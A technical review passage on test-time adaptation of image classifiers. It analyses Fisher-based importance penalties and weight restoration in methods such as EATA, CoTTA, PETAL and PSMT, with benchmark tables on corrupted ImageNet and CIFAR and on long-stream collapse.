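The pseudo-label Fisher leaves out the unlikely labels, which contribute most of the full Fisher when the model is confident. It equals the empirical Fisher of a network that classifies every example correctly. With labelled data, good calibration removes the bias when the model gives the likelier class probability p = 0.9, because the true label is that class nine times in ten. Calibration doesn't help with pseudo-labels, which are always the likelier class.

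The underestimate is at least as large when there are more classes. Let s be the slope of log p for the most probable class. Under the model's own probabilities the slopes average to zero, so the other classes must together offset the amount ps. The smallest contribution they can make to the Fisher while doing so is p²s²/(1 − p). Adding the top class's own contribution, ps², gives

Fᵢ ≥ s² p/(1 − p)

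for each input. The pseudo-label Fisher is s², so at 90% confidence it is at most a ninth of the model Fisher for every weight. Below 50% confidence, which is common with 1,000 classes, it can instead be too large. It also gives no importance to a weight that only moves probability between the second and third choices.

A larger β can't correct the relative contributions of different inputs. An input at p = 0.6 contributes 1,600 times as much as one at p = 0.99 to the pseudo-label Fisher, and about 24 times as much to the model Fisher. By the standard applied earlier, that the penalty should be the same for each input at the point where its predicted class changes, the ratio should be about 130. The model Fisher's ratio is then too small by a factor of about five, and the pseudo-label Fisher's is too large by a factor of about twelve.

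A wrong pseudo-label adds little to the importance when the model is confident in it. If the model is 99% confident in the wrong class, the pseudo-label adds only 0.0001, whereas the true label would add 0.98. Unlike the empirical Fisher, the pseudo-label Fisher therefore doesn't give extra weight to the network's confident mistakes. It is still biased because it always uses the top class, and this bias would remain even if every pseudo-label were correct.

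Drawing each label at random from the model's probabilities would remove the bias with the same number of backward passes, but it would add some random error. With 2,000 inputs, the estimate would typically be off by about 6% if the model were 90% confident on all of them, and by about 22% if it were 99% confident.

There seems to be no published test of sampled labels in test-time adaptation. The closest evidence is van de Ven's comparison on labelled tasks, where sampled labels and true labels gave similar accuracy once each had a suitable λ. That comparison didn't include pseudo-labels, but it suggests that sampling might improve EATA only slightly. Sampling is still the better default because it takes no extra computation.

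### What the filter and the penalty each contribute

Niu and colleagues call EATA without the penalty ETA, so comparing the two separates the effect of the penalty from that of the rest of the method. The table gives error rates in per cent. The ImageNet-C figures are averages over the 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity, and the CIFAR-10-C figures cover all five severity levels.

| Method | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-R |
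|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0 | 28.4 | 63.8 |
| Tent | 57.4 | 20.2 | 57.7 |
| ETA | 51.9 | 19.4 | 54.5 |
| EATA | 52.2 | 19.7 | 54.8 |

These models started over for each kind of corruption. The filter accounts for all of EATA's advantage over Tent, and the penalty increases the error by about 0.3 points on each dataset. That increase is small enough to accept if the penalty prevents forgetting.

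The filter's weights are all above 1, which has much the same effect as raising the learning rate. Niu and colleagues checked whether this explains the gain by running Tent at up to ten times its usual rate. On severe Gaussian noise, EATA's error was 65.0%, while Tent's was 71.6% at its usual rate and higher at every other rate they tried.

The gap between EATA and Tent is much larger when the model is never reset. Niu and colleagues ran the 15 corruptions one after another and tested the model on clean images after each. After the first three, Tent's accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell rapidly to zero. EATA's clean accuracy stayed close to the original model's, and its average error on corrupted images was 52.0%, about the same as with resets. On a shuffled mixture of all 15 corruptions at the highest severity, accuracy was 18.0% without adaptation, 2.3% with Tent and 26.6%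 with EATA.

Tent doesn't always collapse so soon. Guha Majumdar and Saha found no sign of collapse over 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C, but the ImageNet model had received about nine times as many updates by the end of its third corruption.

The main figure on forgetting and the test on mixed corruptions both compare EATA only with Tent. Tent has neither the penalty nor the filter, so these results don't show which of the two prevents the collapse. Much of the protection could well come from the filter, because it removes the uncertain images whose gradients are least reliable.

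Stronger evidence for the penalty comes from a test of how many inputs are needed to measure parameter importance. Niu and colleagues adapted ResNet-50 to severe Gaussian noise using ETA and EATA, measuring importance for EATA on between 200 and 3,000 inputs. With 300 or more inputs, EATA was about as accurate as ETA on the noisy images and much more accurate on clean ones. The two methods differ only in the penalty, so the penalty reduces forgetting, at least for this network and this kind of noise.

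The benefit of the Fisher weighting is less clear. Niu and colleagues report no test of a uniform penalty, which might also work well with only 53,000 parameters to protect. Their results were stable when they estimated the importances from 300 or more inputs, which could mean that a small sample gives good estimates or that the exact values make little difference.

### Clean accuracy after re-adaptation

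Continual-learning tests usually measure forgetting after training has stopped, but Niu and colleagues measure clean accuracy "via (re)adaptation". After the corrupted images, the model keeps adapting as it processes ImageNet's clean validation images, computing μ and σ from the clean batches and updating its scales and shifts. The reference accuracy comes from the original model, tested with Tent running.

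This is a reasonable way to find out whether a deployed model recovers when conditions return to normal. But it combines what the model retained with what it regained during the test, and the penalty helps with both. With the ImageNet settings, each step moves a parameter of importance 0.01 back towards its original value by

2 × 0.00025 × 2,000 × 0.01 = 1%

of the remaining distance. Ignoring momentum and the entropy loss, half the distance is gone after about 70 steps, and a pass through the 50,000 clean images takes 782. Tent has no such pull towards the original weights.

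A researcher could measure retention alone by freezing the scales and shifts as soon as the corrupted images end, then testing on clean images with μ and σ computed from the clean images. Reporting this accuracy beside the re-adapted accuracy would show how much of the clean accuracy the model had kept and how much it had recovered by re-adapting.

The penalty can't prevent all of the damage, because it protects the scales and shifts but not μ and σ. Guha Majumdar and Saha found that adaptation made the model slightly worse on mild corruptions that it already handled well. For the mildest change in brightness, recomputing μ and σ lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, EATA by 0.89 and Tent by 1.14. Most of the loss came from recomputing μ and σ, so no value of β would have prevented it.

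Computing statistics from incoming images also fails when the images arrive one at a time. On severe Gaussian noise, accuracy fell from 2.2% without adaptation to 0.1% with either Tent or ETA. Keeping the latest 64 images in memory and using them as the batch raised ETA's accuracy to 32.4%.

### EATA-C and overconfidence

A later version, EATA-C (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*), is meant to correct the overconfidence that comes from minimising entropy. It replaces the entropy loss but keeps the filter's two thresholds and the Fisher penalty with its hard pseudo-labels.

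EATA-C runs each selected image through the full network and again through a smaller one, made by skipping some layers at random. It trains the smaller network's prediction to match a blend of both networks' predictions, which rewards agreement rather than confidence. It also lowers the entropy of the smaller network's prediction when both networks predict the same class, and raises it when they disagree. Because the smaller network shares its parameters with the full one, this training changes the full network too.

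The next table gives results on severe ImageNet-C with no resets. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points. ViT is a vision transformer.

| Method | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 calibration error | ViT accuracy (%) | ViT calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.9 | 12.6 | 39.8 | 7.5 |
| EATA | 48.4 | 14.3 | 62.6 | 14.6 |
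| EATA-C | 49.5 | 5.7 | 66.7 | 5.1 |

Calibration improves greatly on both networks, while accuracy improves much more on the transformer than on the other network. EATA-C also needs more forward passes, about 83,000 for 50,000 images, although some of those go through the smaller network.

Tan and colleagues tested the penalty separately on the transformer, resetting the model before each corruption. Removing the penalty from the full method lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 65.9% to 65.3%. Across six pairs of variants that differed only in the penalty, adding it raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 points in five and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points in the sixth. The 2022 experiments had shown a small loss. The differences are small, and Tan and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs, so the safest reading is that the penalty has little effect on accuracy under corruption.

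The penalty is also far weaker in EATA-C than in EATA. On ImageNet, β fell from 2,000 to 0.1, while the learning rate for the transformer rose from 0.001 to 0.1. Each step therefore pulls a parameter toward its anchor 200 times more weakly, given the same importance and distance. Because the loss also changed, it is hard to say whether 0.1 is too low. The plots of clean accuracy compare EATA with Tent and omit EATA-C, so they don't show whether the weaker penalty still prevents forgetting.

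### Knowing which inputs are in-distribution

EATA does not need labels, but someone still has to know which inputs resemble the training data, because the importances depend on the inputs used to compute them. If those inputs are corrupted, the penalty protects the model's behaviour on corrupted images, which adaptation is supposed to change.

Niu and colleagues propose using an out-of-distribution detector to find suitable inputs in the incoming stream, and describe this as easy to implement, but they didn't test it in their experiments. *RDumb* (2023) points out that the official code computes the Fisher from clean ImageNet validation images, which contradicts the stated setting, where the model has no access to its training distribution. In their instructions for running the code, Niu, Wu and colleagues likewise ask the user to supply the original ImageNet images, and describe the importances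 as pre-calculated. Guha Majumdar and Saha used 4,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. The published results therefore show how EATA performs with a perfect choice of inputs.

The penalty uses 2,000 images from the clean validation set that is also used to measure forgetting, so it preserves predictions on some of the test images. This should have little effect, since those images are only 4% of the set.

A few unsuitable inputs could greatly change the importance estimates, because the pseudo-label Fisher gives so much weight to uncertain predictions. Suppose 1,980 of 2,000 inputs are clean images that a two-class model predicts with 99% confidence, and the other 20 are corrupted images predicted with 60% confidence. In the one-weight model, the clean images add 1,980 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.2 to the sum, and the corrupted ones add 20 × 0.16 = 3.2. The corrupted images are 1% of the sample but account for 94%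 of the importance, compared with 20% under the model Fisher.

A detector that accepts only confident predictions would exclude those 20 images. It would also exclude uncertain images that are in-distribution, such as a clean photograph of an unusual dog. These images supply most of the importance in a good sample, and the model's predictions on them are the easiest to overturn. The detector would still accept corrupted images with confident predictions, though these would add little to the importance.

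If the detector failed completely, the importances would come entirely from corrupted images. The original ResNet-50 classifies only 2.2% of images correctly under severe Gaussian noise. A penalty based on those images would resist changes to nearly useless predictions, and would give little or no protection to a parameter that matters only for clean photographs. Niu and colleagues report no experiment in which some or all of the inputs used to compute the importances were wrong, so it is unknown how quickly the protection fails.

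In-distribution inputs can still be too narrow a sample. A model protected by Memory Aware Synapses forgot much more of a flower dataset when its importances came from a single species, and a stream from one camera could have the same effect on EATA. Very small samples are a particular concern. Tan and colleagues used only 20 images for a model that labels every pixel of a street scene. Each image contains many pixels, but 20 images can show only a limited range of scenes.

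The simplest solution is for the developer to measure importance before releasing the model, while the training inputs are at hand. The importance values for ResNet-50's scales and shifts would fit in a file of about 0.2 MB. The user would then need no labels, old images or detector. If a model comes without such a file, the best substitute is to measure importance on public images of the same kind as the training images. For an ImageNet model, the validation set that the official code uses is a sensible choice.

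## Using Fisher scores to choose which weights to restore or update

Fisher scores can be used to choose which weights may change, rather than to set the size of a penalty. A model that adapts while in use can restore some weights to their original values, update some layers more slowly, or update only a small selection of weights. All of these approaches can use scores computed from unlabelled inputs. Some methods protect the weights with high scores, while others update only those weights.

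### Restoring weights at random

The first of these methods, CoTTA, uses no scores. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* for models that meet successive changes in conditions. CoTTA keeps two copies of the network, a student that learns from each incoming batch and a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. The teacher's class probabilities q serve as soft pseudo-labels, and the student, with probabilities p, minimises the cross-entropy −Σ_c q_c log p_c. When the original model is unsure about an image, the teacher averages its predictions over 32 randomly altered copies of the image.

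Unlike *Tent* and EATA, CoTTA updates every trainable weight, so adaptation can erase far more of what the model originally learned. To limit this, CoTTA resets each weight to its original value with 1% probability after each step. An adapted value therefore lasts 100 steps on average, enough to cover two kinds of corruption in CIFAR-10-C with batches of 200. On average, the resets shrink a weight's distance from its original value by 1% per step, which is about the effect of a uniform penalty whose strength times the learning rate is 0.01.

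On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, with a WideResNet-28 that was not reset between corruptions, restoration cut the average error from 17.4% to 16.2%. It didn't help over the first three corruptions, where the error was 23.8% without restoration and 24.1% with it, but over the last three it cut the error from 17.7% to 16.3%. One would expect this if restoration repairs damage that builds up over time.

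### Restoring the weights that matter least to the current batch

Brahma and Rai, in *A Probabilistic Framework for Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation* (CVPR 2023), object that random restoration ignores the data. Their method, PETAL, instead uses Fisher scores to choose which weights to restore, and it gives CoTTA's loss a Bayesian basis.

The derivation starts where EWC's does, with the posterior from the original training serving as the prior for what follows. Call an approximation to that posterior q(θ). The new inputs have no labels, so they can't contribute a likelihood. Brahma and Rai instead assume in advance that good weights make the student agree with the teacher, and they lower the prior probability of weights that don't. For M unlabelled inputs this gives, up to a constant,

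log p(θ | old data, new inputs) = log q(θ) − (c/M) Σ H

where H is the cross-entropy between the teacher's and the student's predictions on one input and c sets how much the new inputs count. Without the first term, this is CoTTA's loss. With q a Gaussian that treats the weights as independent, the first term is

−½ Σᵢ (θᵢ − mᵢ)²/vᵢ

where mᵢ and vᵢ are the mean and variance of weight i. This is the EWC penalty with 1/vᵢ in place of λFᵢ.

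PETAL gets the means and variances by training the original model a little longer on its labelled data and recording the weights along the way. Brahma and Rai recorded five sets of weights for the CIFAR models and eight for ImageNet, where the extra training took about five hours. So PETAL needs labels before the model is deployed, but not for the restoration step.

After each update, PETAL scores each weight by its squared gradient, computed from the whole objective on the current batch. It then restores the lowest-scoring weights to their original values, resetting 3% of all weights at each step on the CIFAR datasets and 0.3% on ImageNet. The update already requires this gradient, so scoring adds no backward pass.

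These scores are only loosely a Fisher diagonal. They come from soft pseudo-labels rather than sampled ones, and PETAL squares the batch's average slope rather than squaring each example's slope. They also include the slope of the prior term, log q(θ), which can hide a weight's importance. If that slope and the slope from the teacher's predictions cancel, PETAL treats the weight as unimportant and restores it, even though both terms depend on it.

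### Why the rule runs opposite to EWC's

EWC holds a weight near its old value if it has a high Fisher score on the old data (F_old), whereas PETAL restores a weight to its old value if it has a low score on the current data (F_new). If a weight has moved a distance d from its original value, leaving it there raises the loss on the old task by about ½F_old d², and restoring it raises the loss on the current task by about ½F_new d². EWC penalizes the first increase, while PETAL restores weights for which the second is small, because restoring them barely changes the current predictions. PETAL keeps the adapted values of weights with high scores.

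PETAL's scores therefore don't identify the weights that the old task depends on. Suppose two weights have each moved by 0.1. The first has an importance of 4 on both old and current data, and the second has an importance of 0.04 on both. PETAL restores the second, which lowers the old task's loss by about 0.0002. It leaves the first where it is, which keeps the old task's loss about 0.02 higher than if that weight were restored. This case is probably common, because blurred and clean photographs of the same ten classes are likely to rely on many of the same weights.

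PETAL restores weights that matter to neither task, and this can still be useful. It trains with Adam, which rescales its steps and so can move a weight far even when its gradients are tiny. EWC does little to keep such weights in place, and the noise tests in the 2017 paper suggested that moving them far enough does harm.

The table shows how the choice of weights affected average error, in per cent, at the highest severity. The CIFAR-100-C model is a ResNeXt-29.

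| Method | Weights restored at each step | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | 1%, at random | 16.29 | 32.48 |
| PETAL | None | 16.37 | not reported |
| PETAL | 1%, at random | 16.16 | 31.62 |
| PETAL | 3%, at random | 16.51 | not reported |
| PETAL | 3%, lowest scores | 15.95 | 31.46 |

At a restoration rate of 3%, choosing weights by Fisher score beats choosing them at random by 0.56 points, but random restoration at that rate does worse than restoring nothing. When each method uses its own rate, the advantage is 0.21 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.16 on CIFAR-100-C. The standard deviation over five runs was at most 0.04, so the effect is real but small. On CIFAR-100-C, most of PETAL's lead over CoTTA appears before the Fisher scores are added, and some of it may come from the extra training on the original data.

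PETAL had an error of 62.7% and CoTTA 63.2% on ImageNet-C over ten orders of the corruptions. Brahma and Rai say that the Fisher rule beat the random one on most of these corruptions, but they give no averages.

If the ranking of Fisher scores stays stable from batch to batch, always restoring the lowest-scoring weights resets the same weights each time and never the others. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Object Detection with Adaptive Monitoring and Randomized Restoration* (2024) argues that this can preserve noisy weights and let errors accumulate, while purely random restoration can erase useful weights. Its method multiplies each Fisher score by a random number between 0 and 1 and restores the weights whose product falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a weight with a score of 1 has a 10% chance of being restored and one with a score of 10 has a 1% chance, so no weight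 is permanently exempt.

### Turning scores into learning rates

Park, Kim and colleagues, in *Layer-wise Auto-Weighting for Non-Stationary Test-Time Adaptation*, presented at the WACV conference in 2024, use the scores to decide how fast each layer learns. For each batch they take the gradient of the negative log-likelihood of the model's own predictions, square it, and add the result to a running total for every weight. The square root of a layer's total is its raw score w. They then rescale the scores across layers:

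learning rate = base rate × [(w − w_min)/(w_max − w_min)]^τ

Suppose three layers have raw scores of 1, 2 and 5. With τ = 1, their learning rates are 0, 0.25 and 1 times the base rate. With τ = 0.6, the middle layer's factor rises to 0.44, but the lowest-scoring layer still doesn't learn.

Here, layers with high scores are the ones to adapt. Park and colleagues reason that a steep log-likelihood on the new data indicates that the change of conditions has disturbed a layer, while a flat one suggests the layer already suits that data. In their measurements, scores were lower on the original data than on corrupted images. Defocus blur concentrated learning in the early layers, and noise spread it more evenly. One weakness is that the raw score depends on layer size, because it is computed from a sum over the layer's weights. If one layer has 100 times as many weights as another and all are equally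 sensitive, its raw score is ten times as high.

The updates minimise entropy plus a consistency loss, which trains the model to give an altered copy of an image the same prediction as the original. With the usual three networks (a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C), the average error was 15.7% on CIFAR-10-C, 30.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 60.1% on ImageNet-C. *Tent* without resets averaged 20.7%, 60.9% and 62.6%. The method takes about four times as much computation as *Tent* and an eighth as much as CoTTA.

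Park and colleagues come closest to testing the Fisher scores when they set τ to zero, which gives every layer the full base rate. The error then rose to 37.2% on CIFAR-100-C and 99.6% on ImageNet-C. This comparison exaggerates the value of the scores. They can only lower a layer's learning rate, so removing them makes the whole network learn faster, and that alone could cause the collapse. A fair control would give all layers one lower rate, tuned separately, or shuffle the scores among the layers, but the paper reports neither.

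The paper compares its method with AutoRGN, which sets each layer's learning rate by the size of its gradient relative to the size of its weights. AutoRGN's error rates were 18.1% and 33.2% on the two CIFAR datasets and 62.2% on ImageNet-C. The full method's error was about two points lower on each dataset, but with entropy as its only loss, its error rates were 17.2%, 32.3% and 62.4%. If AutoRGN also used only entropy, which the paper doesn't specify, the Fisher scores reduced error by 0.9 points on both CIFAR datasets and did not help on ImageNet-C.

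Computing the scores takes no labels, but finding a good τ probably requires some. The best value was 0.6 for CIFAR-100-C and 1 for the other two datasets. At 0.6, the error on ImageNet-C was 77.3%, far worse than *Tent*'s.

Accumulating the Fisher scores over the whole stream seems worthwhile, because using only the current batch raised the error by 0.6 to 0.9 points across the three datasets.

### Different rules for student and teacher

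Parameter-selective mean teacher (PSMT), from Tian and Lyu (2024), in *Parameter-Selective Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, keeps CoTTA's pair of networks and applies a Fisher rule to each. The student's loss gains a penalty,

λ Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ,ₜ − θᵢ,ₜ₋₁)²

with the scores computed from the model's own predictions on the previous batch. It looks like EWC, but its anchor is the student's weights one step earlier, not the original model. The penalty partly undoes the latest step of the high-scoring weights, so it slows them down without tying them to a fixed place. With the learning rate at 0.001 and λ at 500, plain gradient descent under a constant slope would move a weight of importance 0.5 at two-thirds of its normal speed. Given enough batches, it could still drift any distance.

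For the teacher, Tian and Lyu compute Fisher scores on the current batch and exempt some weights from the running average. They say this preserves the crucial weights, but in their equations the lowest-scoring 3% stay fixed and all the others are updated. As written, the method slows changes to high-scoring weights in the student but lets those weights change in the teacher.

They tested the two rules separately. The table gives average error in per cent.

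| Student rule | Teacher rule | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 16.3 | 32.7 | 62.6 |
| Yes | No | 15.0 | 30.6 | 60.7 |
| No | Yes | 15.8 | 31.0 | 61.1 |
| Yes | Yes | 14.8 | 30.1 | 59.9 |

The student rule accounts for most of the gain. But no version gives every weight the same score, so the benefit could come from damping the student's steps in general rather than from the Fisher scores.

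The gain from the teacher rule alone is surprisingly large. With CoTTA's smoothing factor, the teacher moves only 0.1% of the way towards the student at each step, so exempting 3% of the weights changes almost nothing unless the same weights stay exempt for hundreds of steps. Adding the teacher rule to the student rule lowers the error on CIFAR-10-C only when the exempt share is 3%. The error is slightly higher at 1% and 10%, and unchanged at 5%.

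Tian and Lyu also compared their method with most of the others on the same three networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EATA | 17.8 | 32.8 | 61.4 |
| CoTTA | 16.3 | 32.7 | 62.6 |
| PETAL | 15.9 | 31.5 | 66.7 |
| Layer-wise auto-weighting | 15.8 | 31.4 | 60.5 |
| PSMT | 14.8 | 30.1 | 59.9 |

PETAL does four points worse than CoTTA on ImageNet-C here, although it was slightly ahead in the ten-order average in its own paper. The difference may come from the batch size or the settings, but it makes the small lead in the paper hard to rely on. EATA, which uses a fixed penalty, ranks last on both CIFAR datasets. This is only weak evidence about penalties in general, because EATA also adapts far fewer weights and has no teacher.

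### Updating only the top-scoring weights

*FIESTA* (2025) adapts a model that recognises facial expressions to one video at a time. It computes the pseudo-label Fisher, as EATA does, but on a few frames of the test video, and updates only the weights with the highest Fisher scores. A median filter smooths the model's output scores over time, and four gradient steps bring the raw outputs closer to the smoothed ones.

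The paper describes the selected weights as the ones most vital to the model's original performance. EWC would penalize changes to those weights most strongly if their Fisher scores were as high on the training data.

The tests ran a network with 92 million weights on the validation videos of AffWild2, a dataset of faces filmed in everyday conditions. F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 and here gives rare expressions as much influence as common ones.

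| Weights updated | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.325 |
| All layers | 91.8 million | 0.300 |
| Early layers | 456,000 | 0.345 |
| Top 0.2% of all weights | 183,000 | 0.341 |
| Top 5% of the early layers | 22,000 | 0.350 |

Most of the improvement comes from confining the updates to the early layers. Selecting 5% of those weights by score adds only 0.005. Selecting from the whole network gives a larger gain, from 0.300 to 0.341, but some of it may come from changing so few weights, which limits the damage a bad update can do. A random selection of the same size would separate this effect from the effect of the scores, but *FIESTA* doesn't include one.

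Averaging the Fisher scores over more frames made them worse. One to three frames were enough, while averaging over 5, 10 or 15 often left the model performing worse than it did at the start. According to the paper, an average over different expressions no longer suits any single frame. Another possibility is that a larger sample is more likely to include a blurred or badly cropped frame, whose uncertain prediction would dominate the pseudo-label Fisher.

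By contrast, *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Super-Resolution with Second-Order Degradation and Reconstruction* (2023) freezes the highest-scoring weights when it adapts a model that sharpens low-resolution images. EWC also protects high-scoring weights, but it only penalizes changes to them. The paper computes the scores once, before adaptation, on clean images. Its loss measures whether the model gives consistent results for rotated and flipped copies of an image, so the scores need no labels.

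### Pausing adaptation altogether

A newer use of Fisher scores is to decide when to adapt a model. *TTSD-FAR* (Aslam, Koerich and colleagues, 2026) uses a video-language model that recognises emotions from footage and speech transcripts, either of which may be missing. When a clip has both, the method hides one from a student adapter and trains the student's internal features to match those of a frozen teacher that receives both. Each student weight's score is a running average of the squared gradient of this matching loss.

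The student stops learning once the scores settle, and starts again when new gradients fall on weights that had low scores when it stopped. Aslam and colleagues prefer this to watching the loss, which can jump because of a few hard clips. However, the gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so hard clips also raise the scores. It may help to compare which weights have large gradients, not only how large the gradients are.

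In experiments, the method's performance held steady over long runs, while that of baselines without restoration declined. The baselines also differ from the method in how they adapt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Fisher switch.

### Protect or adapt

The table sets out what each method does with a high score.

| Method | Loss behind the score | Inputs | A high score means |
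|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Log-likelihood of sampled or true labels | Old data | Protect |
| EATA | Log-likelihood of pseudo-labels | Unlabelled inputs like the old data | Protect |
| Super-resolution method | Consistency between altered copies | Clean images | Protect, by freezing |
| CoTTA | No score | None | Not applicable |
| PETAL | Teacher–student cross-entropy plus log q(θ) | Current batch | Keep the adapted value |
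| Layer-wise auto-weighting | Log-likelihood of the model's own predictions | All batches so far | Adapt the layer faster |
| PSMT, student | Log-likelihood of the model's own predictions | Previous batch | Protect, by slowing |
| PSMT, teacher | Log-likelihood of the model's own predictions | Current batch | Adapt, according to the equations |
| FIESTA | Cross-entropy with pseudo-labels | One to three frames of the test video | Adapt |

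Methods treat high-scoring weights differently mostly because they compute the scores on different data. A high score on old data is a reason to hold the weight still, as in EWC. A high score on current data means that a small change to the weight would change the current predictions a lot, so the weight is an efficient one to adapt. But a wrong pseudo-label also does the most damage through such a weight, which is a reason to slow it down, as the PSMT student does. Whether to adapt the weight or slow it down should depend on how reliable the adaptation loss is.

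A natural way to use both kinds of score is to rank weights by the current score divided by the old one, since the best weights to adapt matter a great deal to the current inputs and very little to the old ones. None of these methods does this. PETAL comes closest, because log q(θ) carries information from the old data while the restoration rule uses the current batch.

Better controls would also help. *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the kind of comparison that *FIESTA* lacks, though for fine-tuning rather than test-time adaptation. It selects parameters by how much the structure of the Fisher scores is still changing during training. It compared this signal with the size of the Fisher scores, the size of the gradients and a random choice, leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Its own signal performed best overall across eight image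 tasks.

A simple control for test-time adaptation is to shuffle the Fisher scores within each layer, restore or update the same number of weights, and retune the learning rate. If the shuffled version does as well, the benefit comes from how many weights are restored or updated in each layer, and choosing individual weights by Fisher score adds nothing.

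## Keeping protection working over long streams

A deployed model may adapt for months, but most test-time results come from streams of fewer than 12,000 updates. On longer streams, many methods end up less accurate than the model they started from. EATA's fixed penalty does better than most, though restoring the original weights every 1,000 steps usually works better.

### What changes when adaptation never stops

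In supervised training, a wrong prediction produces a gradient that corrects it, but entropy minimisation has no such correction. In the one-weight, two-class model from earlier, the slope of the entropy is −θp(1 − p), so gradient descent always makes the likelier class likelier. If the model gives the wrong class a probability of 60%, each update raises that probability, and without a penalty it keeps climbing towards 100%.

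A penalty anchored at the original weight stops the climb because its pull grows as the weight moves away. The wrong class settles at about 91% with a penalty stiffness of 0.1, and at about 67% with 0.5.

The penalty also limits useful changes. Suppose a camera lens is permanently scratched, which moves the best value of a weight away from its anchor. If the new loss has curvature h and the penalty has curvature k, the weight moves only h/(h + k) of the way to its new best value, or halfway when h and k are equal, however long the stream runs.

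EATA's fixed importances also become less accurate as the model moves away from its original weights, and they contain nothing about what it has learned since deployment.

Chuah, Tennakoon and Bab-Hadiashar (2025) directly tested the effect of wrong predictions in *Revisiting Entropy Minimization for Long-Sequence Continual Test-Time Adaptation*. They ran *Tent* on a ResNet-50 through Gaussian noise, impulse noise and defocus blur, with 50,000 images of each. They used the true labels to let one copy learn only from images it had classified correctly, a second only from images it had got wrong, and a third from both. The first copy's confidence stayed stable. The second grew steadily more confident in its wrong predictions while its accuracy fell, and the third did the same more slowly. They call this memorising noisy labels. They point out that the usual benchmark, with 5,000 images per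 corruption, allows only 78 updates on each, which seems too few for the effect to appear.

### A benchmark of 7.5 million images

*RDumb* introduced Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), a test ten times as long as all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in a row. Each run has 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 batches of 64. Every image has two corruptions, and one gradually fades as the other grows. Severities are set so that an unadapted ResNet-50 stays close to a target accuracy of 34% (Easy), 17% (Medium) or 2% (Hard). A large fall in an adapting model's accuracy therefore points to damage to the model rather than harder images. Each difficulty level has nine runs, which combine three speeds of change with three orders of corruption.

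The RDumb paper also proposed a deliberately simple method of the same name, which runs ETA (EATA without the penalty) and restores the original weights every 1,000 steps. The table gives the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 in per cent.

| Method | ImageNet-C in a row | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed μ and σ only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
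| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

The paper defines collapse as accuracy below that of the unadapted model. Tent, CoTTA and three other methods collapsed at every difficulty level of CCC, and ETA collapsed on Medium and Hard. Of the earlier methods that update weights, only EATA stayed above the unadapted model throughout.

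ETA and EATA differ only in the penalty, so this is the clearest evidence that the penalty prevents collapse. Niu and colleagues' original experiments did not show how much of the protection came from the filter, and here the filter alone fails. On the shorter stream, the penalty would seem unhelpful, since ETA is two points ahead of EATA.

Short tests can also lead to a poor choice of penalty strength. On a short stream of held-out corruptions, EATA scored 47.1% with β = 100 and 44.0% with the standard 2,000. But on CCC-Hard, it scored 3.8% with β = 100 and 8.7% with β = 2,000.

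### When the fixed penalty fails

EATA did collapse with a vision transformer. On CCC-Medium it scored 38.5%, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb. Strengthening the penalty lowered accuracy further, to 27.8% at β = 3,000 and 16.5% at β = 4,000. One possible cause is the stability limit described earlier, beyond which the most important weights overshoot their anchors.

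Another possible cause is the choice of inputs. *RDumb* measured importance on the first 2,000 images of the stream, which were already corrupted, while the official code uses clean images. The penalty still prevented collapse with the ResNet-50, which suggests that a steady pull towards the original weights matters more than accurate importances.

Later tests of EATA gave conflicting results. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) reports similar results on the two easier levels, but its EATA collapsed to 0.8% on CCC-Hard. The paper used different code, so the importances or other settings may explain the gap.

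Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, repeated the CIFAR-10-C sequence 20 times. EATA's average accuracy was 61.6%, down from 79.8% for a single pass. This was above the unadapted model's 56.5% but far below the 79.1% from recomputing μ and σ alone. Tent fell to 20.1% in the same test, although *RDumb* had found that Tent didn't collapse even after 100 million corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Collapse evidently depends on the set-up as well as the length of the stream.

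### A uniform penalty does most of the work

Chuah and colleagues ran a comparison missing from the original EATA experiments, a uniform penalty against none. They also tried a weighted version,

λ Σₗ ψₗ² ‖Wₗ − Wₗ⁰‖²

where Wₗ⁰ and Wₗ are the original and current weights of normalisation layer l, and ψₗ is the cosine similarity between them. This needs neither labels nor old inputs. The table gives error rates in per cent without EATA's filter.

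| Penalty | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C, 5,000 images per corruption | ImageNet-C, 50,000 images per corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2 | 62.6 | 94.5 |
| Uniform | 32.9 | 62.4 | 59.3 |
| Weighted by similarity | 32.1 | 61.9 | 57.2 |

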